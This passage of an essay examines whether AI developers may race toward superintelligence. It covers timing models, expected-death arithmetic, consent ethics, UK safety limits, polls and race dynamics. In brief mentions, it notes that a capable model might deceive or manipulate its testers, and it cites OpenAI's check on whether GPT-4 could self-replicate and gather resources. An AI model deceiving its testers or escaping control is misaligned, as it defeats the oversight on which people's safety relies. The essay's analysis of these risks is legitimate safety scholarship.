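which is true for any *x* below about 97%. More generally, let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of life before and after. Launching is better than never launching if

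*x* < 1 − *q*₀*m*₁/(*q*₁*m*₀).

The argument does not depend on people living for centuries. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

But people could also launch later, when it is safer. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls steadily at a rate *r* as research continues, so that after *t* years it is *p*₀e⁻ʳᵗ. Waiting makes success likelier, but some people die before the launch. The delay that gives people the most years of life is

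*T* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no delay if that comes out negative. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is more than nine years. Very fast safety progress makes a short wait sufficient and very slow progress makes even a long wait nearly useless, so both favour an early launch.

Bostrom finds that if people care 3% less about each successive year, a 50% risk that research cannot reduce is no longer worth taking at all. He also expects safety research to go fastest just after the first sufficiently capable system exists, when researchers can study it directly. So he favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing, usually for months or a few years. He cautions that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular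 policy. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI. He finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances, although he is 58 and so, by Bostrom's reasoning, has more to gain from speed than most people.

### What a year of delay costs

A simpler calculation shows how much a year's delay would have to reduce extinction risk to be worthwhile. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously, that AI would prevent all of those deaths. With 8.2 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay therefore prevents more expected deaths than it causes if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.73 percentage points (60 divided by 82). If AI would prevent only half of the yearly deaths, the threshold falls to 0.37 points.

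Counting deaths treats the death of a child and the death of a ninety-year-old as equal losses. One could count years of life instead. Suppose AI would give everyone 20 more years. The 60 million people who die during the delay would lose 20 years each, or 1.2 billion years in all. A percentage point of extinction risk still means 82 million expected deaths, but those people would have had an average of 60 years left, so the expected loss is 4.9 billion years. To break even, the delay now has to cut the risk by only about 0.24 percentage points.

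If AI instead made everyone young and gave them all 1,400 years to live, people about to die would gain as much as anyone else, and the figure would return to 0.73. Very long lives therefore make launching look far better than never launching, but they are no reason to hurry, because extinction would prevent them too.

A delay has to achieve more than this in Bostrom's model, because he assumes that 2.5% of people die each year. The real figure is 0.73%. He uses 2.5% because, at a constant rate, it gives people an average of 40 more years to live, but most people's risk of death is low now and will rise later. The simplification exaggerates how many people would die during short delays, which are the kind he usually recommends. If the starting risk is 10% and falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives no delay with his death rate but about five years with the real one, or slightly less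 if one allows for people getting older as they wait.

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. If the risk is 10% and a two-year delay would halve it, waiting lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, while about 1.5% of people now alive would die during the delay. A developer that believed this and had no rivals should wait, even if it cared only about people now alive and expected AI to abolish death. Launching immediately would be right only if the risk was already very low or research was hardly reducing it. A real developer has rivals, so it would also have to consider whether they would wait.

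### People who are not yet alive

Bostrom (2003) came to a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste*, where he counted the future generations who could live if civilisation spread to other stars. By his most cautious estimate, each second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies loses the chance of more than ten trillion lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years loses a minute fraction of the possible lives, while extinction loses all of them. He concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

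On this view, building superintelligence sooner is valuable mainly if it makes extinction less likely. It might, since a superintelligence could help people avoid wars or defend themselves against engineered diseases. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these other dangers against the danger from AI. If the other dangers add up to a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, people should wait as long as another year would cut the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Someone who counts only the living would wait only if the cut were more than 0.73 points. Binder was surprised at how easily accepting a risk of a few per cent could still be rational for humanity, and warned that selfish people would accept more.

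One of Jones's results seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*. When he gives the future much more weight and assumes that AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%. But people in his model must adopt AI now or never, so refusing it would leave every later generation with shorter lives. If they could adopt it later, after making it safer, those generations would lose very little. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk cannot fall further.

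Someone who thinks there is no duty to bring people into existence can reject the argument from future generations. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader argued that most people act as if they hold this view, since they are having fewer children than ever and their politics is nearly all about the living. Bostrom wrote that he does not think the paper's perspective, which considers only people now alive, is correct, but that it may be part of a more plausible one. A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive is happy. The critic added that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality, which few people alive today would wish they had done.

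### Cures from less dangerous AI

Weaker or more specialised AI might find many of the cures cited as benefits of superintelligence. Amodei's own examples of success include AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins and poses no risk of taking over the world. Its creators won a Nobel Prize for it.

Amodei expects far more from an AI that does everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and telling people which ones to run. A system that general would have many of the abilities that make AI dangerous. But he also thinks that slow experiments, poor data and the need for trials would initially limit even a country of geniuses. Greater intelligence might eventually get around some of these obstacles, but it would add less at first. The medical argument is therefore a good reason to build something like his country of geniuses, but a much weaker reason to build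 anything far more capable. A developer whose aim is cures should want the least capable system that can find them.

Cures from safer AI would also reduce the harm of waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom says that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, since most people could expect to live that long. He doubts that AI just short of human level would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through trials and then reach people around the world. That is a fair point, but the treatments a superintelligence invented would face some of the same delays, and he assumes in his main model that death rates fall at the moment of launch.

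### Probabilities that nobody knows

Jones says that his figures for the annual risk are "completely made up". Raising the figure from 1% to 2% reduced the best length of time to use AI in his model from 40 years to zero. The best delay in Bostrom's analysis depends on how quickly research reduces the risk, which is at least as hard to estimate as the risk itself.

Defenders of building can rightly reply that those who refuse to build are guessing too, but everyone's guesses about benefit and risk must be consistent with each other. Jones points out that AI seems most likely to threaten extinction in the same cases where it could make people immensely richer. A developer who counts the cures a superintelligence could produce must therefore also estimate the danger of a superintelligence, rather than that of a helpful chatbot.

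Uncertainty also gives developers one reason to wait, because they can still launch later but could never reverse an extinction. Bostrom models a decision-maker who begins with no idea whether the risk is nearer 1% or 99%, and who tests the system repeatedly as research makes it safer. In the model, the best policy usually involves some delay, and the delay is longer if the system keeps failing its tests. He adds that testing is useful only if the people in charge will let the results change their decision.

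The answer also depends on how cautious people are. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. He accounts for this with a figure from health economics, but that figure implies only very mild caution. Someone that cautious would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death if they otherwise got twice as many years, but plenty of people would refuse at much better odds.

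### Who gains and who dies

Anyone who simply adds up expected benefits ignores who receives them. Jones treats the death of 10% of people as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He notes that many people feel the two are different, and that accounting for this could lower the acceptable risk.

The same problem affects Bostrom's simple comparison, because he allows the risk to be read as the expected share of people who die. Killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42, and almost everybody would still think it monstrous. Bostrom does not recommend anything of the kind, but the example shows that an act can raise average life expectancy and still be plainly wrong.

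People would also have quite different stakes in a launch. Someone about to die of cancer has almost nothing to lose, while a healthy ten-year-old could lose seventy years and would probably still be alive if superintelligence arrived more safely two decades later. Decker's remark about shuffling deaths leaves out this difference. As a reader of Decker objected, when people die matters a great deal if the standard is the welfare of the living.

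Bostrom replies that many people give extra weight to the interests of the worst off, and that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch. But a person who dies at ten seems much worse off than one who dies at eighty. Bostrom considers the view that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but that living much longer adds little, and he accepts that it would justify significantly longer delays. He rejects the view because he thinks it largely reflects the illness and loneliness that now come with old age, which superintelligence might cure.

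The comparison with surgery does not help here, because a heart patient risks their own life for their own benefit and can refuse. A surgeon who operated on everyone in a ward, including healthy visitors, could not justify it by showing that their average life expectancy had gone up. Bostrom could answer that delay also sacrifices some people for others, since people who are old or ill now would die so that younger people could have a safer launch. That is a serious harm, and a good reason not to wait longer than the extra safety is worth. But if the risk is roughly 10%, and research is reducing it by even a tenth each year, a developer free to choose its own launch date should still wait several years.

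## The case that no one may impose this risk without consent

By Bostrom's figures, launching a superintelligence with a 10% chance of killing everyone would still add centuries to the average life. A critic can accept those figures and still object that a company has no right to take that risk with other people's lives without their consent.

A man may bet his own savings on a horse at generous odds, but he may not bet his neighbour's, even if he means to hand over all the winnings. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out that it likewise matters whether someone risks their own life or another person's to earn a fortune. Risk analysts usually multiply the badness of each outcome by its probability and add up the results, which leaves out who runs the risk and who gains. Hansson imagines a polluting factory whose economic benefits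 to Sweden as a whole exceed the damage to health. The sum favours the factory, although its neighbours suffer all the damage and get only a small share of the money.

Hansson's harder example is a gas leak at a chemical plant. One repairman can stop it, but he would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. The alternative is to release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 people nearby a one in a thousand chance of dying. On average, releasing the gas would kill ten people and sending the repairman would kill fewer than one. Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send him. If the repairman volunteered, most of the difficulty would disappear, which suggests that much of it comes from sending him without his consent.

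Adding up expected deaths works best for decisions that people make many times. If a seat-belt law cuts expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, it will save about 100 people every year, because there are enough accidents for luck to even out. Hansson observes that nothing can even out a nuclear war, and the same is true of a superintelligence that kills everyone. A person might still rationally accept a single bet at good odds, but they would not have the near-certainty that the seat-belt law offers.

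### When a risk violates a right

If people have a right not to be killed, they presumably also have some right that others not gamble with their lives. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights would itself violate them. Hansson explains why this is hard to answer in his entry on risk for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If every chance counts, nobody may drive through a town, since each journey slightly endangers the people who live there. Counting only chances above some limit avoids this problem, but somebody has to say where the limit is. Nozick noted that believers in such rights think it wrong to steal even a penny or a pin. Since they set no minimum for theft, it is unclear why they should set one for risk.

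AI developers can point out that drivers, farmers and builders all expose strangers to some danger without asking them, as did the people who introduced railways and electricity. Developers are therefore not wrong merely because they do the same.

It is often easy to tell whether a risk is acceptable without knowing exactly where the limit is. Motorists endanger strangers too, but nobody thinks this permits someone playing Russian roulette to point the gun at a stranger. That would carry a one in six chance of death, and a one in ten chance is not very different.

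Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, suggests that some of the puzzles come from thinking of risk only as probability. We can also ask how abnormal the harm would be, meaning how much explanation it would need. If a careful driver kills a pedestrian, something unusual must have happened, such as a burst tyre. If someone fires a revolver with a million chambers and one bullet, and it goes off, nothing unusual has happened. On this account it could be wrong to fire the revolver at somebody and permissible to drive past them, even if the drive were more likely to kill them. Building superintelligence looks more like firing the revolver, because it would not take a freak accident to explain why it killed everyone, at least while Hubinger can say that his company has no plan for aligning it.

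### Risks that people share fairly

Hansson starts from the premise that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that other considerations can override it. In his view, a fair exchange would do so. One person may endanger another by driving because the other may do the same, and both gain more from driving than they lose. People exchange different kinds of risk in the same way. He proposes that exposing someone to a danger is acceptable if it is part of an "equitable social system of risk-taking that ...".

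This explains why ordinary life can be full of risks that nobody individually agreed to. It is a weaker defence of AI developers, because most people have no comparable danger to impose on a frontier company in return. Drivers also accept speed limits, licences and compulsory insurance, which pays their victims, but after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

Developers can answer that the people they endanger also stand to gain. A peasant farmer's children might live to 150 because of a risk that Anthropic took, and if the benefits were large enough, almost everyone would be better off even after allowing for the danger. This is a serious reply, but it would be stronger if anything obliged developers to share the benefits. The farmer faces the same risk of extinction as an AI company's founder, who is already rich, but can only hope to receive any cures. The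 farmer could still object to an early launch that is better than having no superintelligence, if a safer launch a few years later would be better still.

### What each person could reject

Another way to judge a risk is to ask whether anyone exposed to it could reasonably reject it. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. They weigh one person's complaint against another's, without adding complaints together, so small benefits to a million people cannot outweigh one person's death.

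Contractualists disagree about whether to judge people's complaints about a risk before or after the outcome is known. Suppose a government puts a drug in the water supply that will spare a million people a headache and kill one of them, and nobody can tell whom. Beforehand, each person has a one in a million chance of dying and is certain to avoid a headache. People often take similar risks for small comforts, so nobody has much of a complaint. Afterwards, one person has died to save others from headaches, and that person's complaint is overwhelming. Judging beforehand seems to allow too much, but judging afterwards seems to forbid air travel and most building work, since both are practically certain to kill somebody eventually.

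The two approaches give nearly the same result for extinction, because everyone would share the same fate. Either everyone has a complaint or nobody does, and on Hubinger's figure the chance that everyone does is at least one in ten. The complaint should be discounted by its probability, since counting it in full however unlikely it was would rule out anything with the slightest chance of starting a disaster. Each person can therefore object to at least a one in ten chance of losing the rest of their life.

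But there may be an equally serious objection to waiting, since someone with incurable cancer could reasonably reject a delay, just as a healthy child could reasonably reject an early launch. Contractualism therefore supports critics less decisively than they might expect, and much depends on whether endangering the child is worse than leaving the patient unaided.

A developer also cannot work out what people would agree to if they thought clearly. Hansson points out that reasonable people follow different rules when they face uncertainty. A cautious person and a gambler can understand the same odds equally well and make opposite choices, so good odds do not prove that everyone would consent.

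### The taxi and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) asks the reader to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5. He thinks Altman has more reason for restraint because nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, the stakes are vastly greater, and the driver at least asked the passengers first.

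The second difference is less clear than he suggests, because the possible benefits of AI are also vastly greater than saving five minutes. In a fairer version of the story, one passenger is bleeding to death and the hospital is across the canal. The jump might then be worth a 1% or even a 10% risk. But the driver should still ask the others first, and it would be outrageous for him to go ahead on his own calculation alone.

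Häggström points to the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion, as a striking precedent for risking everything on the planet. Before the test, physicists considered whether it might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it probably would not, and three of them looked into it more closely. Their report judged ignition very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The report is dated 1946, so it is better evidence of the doubt that remained after the test than of what anyone had read before it.

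He finds a passage similar to that sentence in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI considered whether the model could replicate itself and gather resources without human help. It concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable of" this, added that more research was needed to understand the risks, and released the model.

Both decisions turned out well, and scientists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited. That does not justify the decisions, just as a lucky guess does not justify the doctor who picks between drugs B and C. In each case a few people concluded that the danger was small and went ahead on behalf of everyone. The physicists had more of an excuse, since they were working in secret during a war and their calculation rested on known physics, while OpenAI was testing a system that nobody fully understood. A developer who agrees with Hubinger about superintelligence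 is in a worse position than either group, because neither thought its risk was anywhere near 10%.

Hansson illustrates why people should want more assurance when more is at stake. Someone who has carefully checked a revolver may say he knows it is empty. If a friend then points it at his head and asks whether she may pull the trigger, he can sensibly say no. The evidence has not changed, but he would now die if he were wrong.

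Häggström also discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who calls the highest extinction risk that a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter". Aaronson's own is 2%, because he thinks AI might save humanity from the many other dangers it faces. Häggström does not name a figure, but he thinks the acceptable risk is far lower than the present one, which he puts in double digits. Even a one in a million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, although he is reluctant to prohibit something because of that calculation alone. He also warns against applying the limit separately to every new model. If each release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. Moreover, Faust staked only his own soul, and a personal limit cannot settle what risks someone may impose on others.

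Häggström argues that developers must show that a model's risk is small before they release it, and that their tests cannot show this. No finite number of tests covers everything a model will encounter, a capable model might deceive its testers, and it could start manipulating them before they had any results. He concludes that building ever more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees is "morally impermissible".

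### The limit for a chemical plant

Governments already decide how much danger a business may impose on the public. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates dangerous industries. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives upper limits for any individual's risk of death. The limit is one in 1,000 a year for workers and one in 10,000 a year for members of the public when a business endangers them "in the wider interest of society". HSE treats a risk above these limits as unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless the business can reduce it or there are exceptional reasons to allow it.

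Hubinger's estimate is easy to put in the same terms. If the chance of extinction is 10% over ten years and is the same each year, the yearly chance *r* satisfies

(1 − *r*)¹⁰ = 0.9,

so *r* is about 1.05%, or one in 95. That is roughly 100 times HSE's limit for the public, and Hubinger said that the risk was more than 10%. HSE puts a person's background chance of dying at about one in a hundred a year, averaged over a lifetime, so AI would approximately double it.

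HSE separately proposes that the risk of an industrial accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it is above one in 5,000 a year. Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction is more than 50 times that limit.

HSE calls its figures guidelines, and it derived the limit for disasters from industrial sites, so it does not claim that the number fits every kind of hazard. It also says that the limits "rarely bite", because public concern often makes a risk unacceptable before it reaches them and most industries are much safer than they require. Between 1994 and 1999, for example, gas killed about one in 1.5 million people in Britain each year.

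A developer could argue that there are exceptional reasons for imposing the risk, since AI might reduce the background risk by curing diseases. HSE itself notes that electricity kills some people every year but saves many more. However, it is discussing a yearly risk of around one in a million, about ten thousand times smaller than the one Hubinger fears.

The weakest part of the comparison is the source of its numbers. HSE expects risk estimates to rest on the best available science, while Hubinger's is a personal judgement. A developer who sincerely and reasonably put the risk at one in a thousand over the decade would be within the limit. The comparison counts against anyone whose estimate is much higher than that, including people who think Hubinger's is ten times too high. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial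 Superintelligence*, call accepting a 10% chance of extinction "wholly inconsistent with how we manage other risks". They are right about the inconsistency, though the international halt they want needs further argument.

### Asking eight billion people

No company could obtain the consent of everyone on Earth, and Hansson agrees that requiring it would be absurd. If everybody had a veto, anyone could stop a neighbour from driving or from heating a house with coal, which would produce a "society of stalemates". Häggström accepts that the medical rule of informed consent fits large technologies badly for the same reason. Nobody can opt out of superintelligence the way a patient can opt out of an operation, and a rule that let each person block it would have stopped most technological progress long ago.

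People answerable to the public can consent to a risk on its behalf, which is a middle course between asking everyone and asking no one. HSE based its limit for disasters on the risk from industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. The residents did not consent individually, but people answerable to them knew about the danger and made the decision. Häggström wants democratic consent to AI too, through elections in which the risk is a central issue and voters are well informed, but in August 2025 he saw nothing like this happening.

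Later that year, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, as Scher and colleagues report. Under these terms, a popular vote would not be enough if scientists still thought the project unsafe.

American polls suggest that developers do not have this support. Public First questioned 2,064 adults for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, a few days after Coxon resigned. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In the same poll, 48% said that AI was good enough and development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue for its benefits. A pause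 was favoured by 58% of Kamala Harris's voters and 44% of Donald Trump's. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported another poll the next month, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly.

Few of these people seem to want AI abolished. Americans would rather slow it down than stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits, and 35.6% thought it would be irresponsible not to create it. But those questions were about AI in general, and a person can welcome medical software without accepting a one-in-ten chance of extinction.

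The public's fear of AI may also be weak. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought that AI was likely to cause human extinction, yet only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Even if this means that the public does not really object, developers still need its permission, and an inattentive public has not given it. These polls also covered only Americans, who are about one in 25 of the people at risk.

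People's use of AI products is weak evidence that they consent to the risk. In October 2025, 53% of Americans told the pollster YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity, and 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). But someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has not agreed to whatever the company builds next, and would be in just as much danger if they stopped using chatbots.

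Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the right to life in international law obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even if nobody is certain how large it is. If they are right, a government that has done nothing has neglected its duty, and a company cannot claim the public's permission on the grounds that the government allowed its work.

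### The people who would die waiting

If developers hold back, sick people who never agreed to wait will die of diseases that AI might have cured. Since people may die without having consented whichever choice developers make, a developer could argue that the decision should depend only on how many would die in each case.

People who think letting someone die is as bad as killing them should find this convincing. For them, the answer depends on how large the benefits are and how much safer a delay would make the launch. But most people think killing is worse and that there are limits on how far rescuers may endanger others.

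An ambulance driver may go through a red light, which puts pedestrians in some danger for the sake of a patient they have never met. This is acceptable because the pedestrians might need an ambulance themselves one day, the law regulates when drivers may do it, and the extra risk to each pedestrian is tiny. It would not be acceptable for the driver to take a one in ten chance of killing everyone in the town, including the patient, even if there were more patients in the back, and the driver could not excuse this risk by saying that the patients had not agreed to a slower journey. Whether it matters that another driver would take the same route is a separate question.

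The sick should have a say, and a public decision would give them one. If the benefits are as large as developers believe, the old, the sick and their families would have good reason to vote for going ahead, and many healthy people might join them. Some of the sick would doubtless prefer to wait because they fear the risk to their children. A company that launches a system before the public has decided takes the decision away from all of them.

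## The case that joining the race makes it more dangerous

Someone who objects to building AI without consent would still object if a developer's participation in the race made everyone slightly safer. Other critics judge developers by results, and think joining the race makes the results worse. Some of them believe nobody can build superintelligence safely, so it hardly matters who builds it first. Others believe competition pushes developers into risks that none of them would take alone.

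### Why it might not matter who wins

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that present methods do not produce AI that does what its operators intend. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that fixing this would normally take a lot of trial and error, but that nobody would survive the first serious error with a superintelligence. They argue that developers' good intentions do not help, because an AI does not automatically adopt the preferences of the people closest to it. They compare AI developers unfavourably with the operators at Chernobyl, who had safety manuals, even though they neglected them, and a reactor that physicists understood.

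Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* that reckless companies can still be competent enough to succeed. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years, and Boeing's managers knew about the flaw behind two crashes that killed 346 people, yet both companies are still giants. They think Anthropic seems cautious only next to its rivals. They write that a company that believes its rivals force it to race should be begging world leaders to stop everyone. Amodei does now ask governments to slow the industry down, though he still rejects a pause.

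Their claim that it doesn't matter who wins requires both that the risk be high and that careful developers fail almost as often as careless ones. They expect this because care cannot replace the knowledge that developers lack. A conscientious surgeon who tried to transplant a heart in 1700 would have killed the patient as surely as a drunken one. A careful developer could refuse to proceed, as the surgeon could, and Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it lost faith in safe AI, but stopping would not protect people from careless developers who continued.

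Whether AI developers are in that surgeon's position depends on how hard alignment is. Lawfare's review of the book calls its thesis unproven, partly because nobody has settled that question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks the verdict on Anthropic also depends on how hard alignment is.

### How competition erodes safety

A race can add to the danger even if alignment is fairly easy. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how, using a simple model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability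 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an *e* of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an *e* of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than letting an equally safe rival win. On the other hand, it already had a 1 in *n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster likelier. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss:

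*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

In the model, *n* is the number of teams, *e* is their enmity, and *μ* is how much skill matters. If *μ*/(*en*) is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), which rises with the number of teams and their enmity. It falls when skill matters more, because a team then gains less by cutting corners.

The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* is 2, meaning the capability gap between two teams can be up to twice what a team gains by dropping every precaution.

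| Whose capability each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can see how close the next team is. The leader's safety level is then its lead divided by *e*, so a leader with a rival just behind takes hardly any precautions, however capable it is.

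Extra teams do not always add danger. If skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals. With *μ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five.

AI developers in 2026 know too much about one another for that exception to apply. Outside testers publish comparisons of their models, and the leaders are close together. In August, SpaceX's Grok 4.6 scored about the same as one of OpenAI's best models on a widely watched index, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). That puts the industry nearer the bottom row of the table. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy has its own drawback, however, because it makes trust and agreement harder.

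### Two developers and a prize

A smaller game shows when a developer has reason to hold back even if its rival doesn't hold back. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to go slow or fast. If both go slow, they split the prize evenly and the risk of catastrophe is 5%. If only one goes fast, it gets 80, the other gets 20, and the risk is 15%. If both go fast, they split the prize evenly, but the risk is 25%. A catastrophe destroys the prize, and each developer counts the catastrophe itself as a further loss of *L*.

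| This developer, its rival | Risk | Its share | Expected value | If *L* = 100 | If *L* = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, slow | 5% | 50 | 47.5 − 0.05*L* | 42.5 | 32.5 |
| Fast, slow | 15% | 80 | 68 − 0.15*L* | 53 | 23 |
| Slow, fast | 15% | 20 | 17 − 0.15*L* | 2 | −28 |
| Fast, fast | 25% | 50 | 37.5 − 0.25*L* | 12.5 | −37.5 |

Whatever the rival does, going fast instead of slow changes a developer's expected value by 20.5 − 0.1*L*, so going fast is better for the developer only if *L* is below 205. When *L* is 100, both go fast and get 12.5 each, although each would get 42.5 if both went slow. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. When *L* is 300, each should go slow even if the other goes fast.

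A loss of 205 is only about twice the whole prize, or four times an even share. Developers who claim to weigh extinction heavily presumably think it is much worse than that. In this game, they could not defend going fast by pointing to a rival, because going fast makes the outcome they most fear more likely. Counting cures for disease as part of the prize would not help their case, because people would get most of those cures whichever developer won.

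A developer could reply that the game exaggerates how much risk a second fast company adds. If one company going fast already makes the risk 15%, and a second raises it only to 16%, the second should go fast unless it counts catastrophe as a loss of more than 2,500. This smaller increase may be more realistic when several rivals are already racing. But 2,500 is only 25 times the prize, and someone considering the deaths of eight billion people might well put the loss higher.

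The game's most important omission is that developers may differ in how careful they are. Suppose a careless rival is going fast. The risk is 20% if the careful developer goes slow and 18% if it goes fast too, because the careful developer might then win. Going slow is now worth 16 − 0.2*L* and going fast is worth 41 − 0.18*L*, so going fast is better however large *L* is. The more the careful developer dreads extinction, the more reason it has to hurry. As in the break-even condition, a developer who weighs extinction heavily can race without contradicting itself only if it believes that its own speed makes a catastrophe less likely, and two rivals can easily both believe this about themselves.

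### The companies that were meant to be safer

DeepMind was once well ahead of other AI developers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* speculates that DeepMind hoped to gather the talent in one place under people who cared about safety. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, has said that as superintelligence got closer it might be best to pause, so that the world's best mathematicians could study the systems and perhaps prove their limits. A company can pause much more easily when no competitor is close behind.

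OpenAI's founding in 2015 gave DeepMind a serious rival. According to Alton's *The end is nigh*, Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, and Altman has credited him with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

There is good evidence that OpenAI then sped up the field. Amodei and several others who later founded Anthropic led its work on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2020 they published evidence that such models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power, so every other laboratory could see what to spend its money on. Google researchers had invented the design underlying these models, but the company treated chatbots as urgent only after ChatGPT succeeded in late 2022. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, has since said that its creation and Anthropic's later split from it unintentionally accelerated AI.

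Defenders can reply that the ideas were already public and chips were improving, so another company would soon have done the same. That is plausible, but "soon" could mean six months or several years. A delay of a few years would have mattered a lot if, as Amodei now argues, even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic probably did little to speed up the race at first, since it held back its first model and OpenAI started the chatbot race regardless. But by September 2026 Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, preparing to sell shares to the public, and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, as Karpf notes. A leader with that much to offer investors gives its rivals a target and a reason to spend more. However, SpaceX and Meta had almost caught up by then, so the race would probably have remained fierce without Anthropic.

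In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But CA23 thinks Anthropic's strategy is to race to build the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead to do alignment research, and expects that lead to be less than a month.

Musk started his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. According to Fortune (2023), he thought that AGI was inevitable and that spectators would not decide how it turned out. He also didn't want a single company to monopolise AI. Several companies could restrain one that tried to use its AI to seize power, which is a real advantage of having more developers that both models leave out. Preventing a monopoly was a better reason for founding OpenAI, when DeepMind had few serious rivals, than for founding xAI, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already competing.

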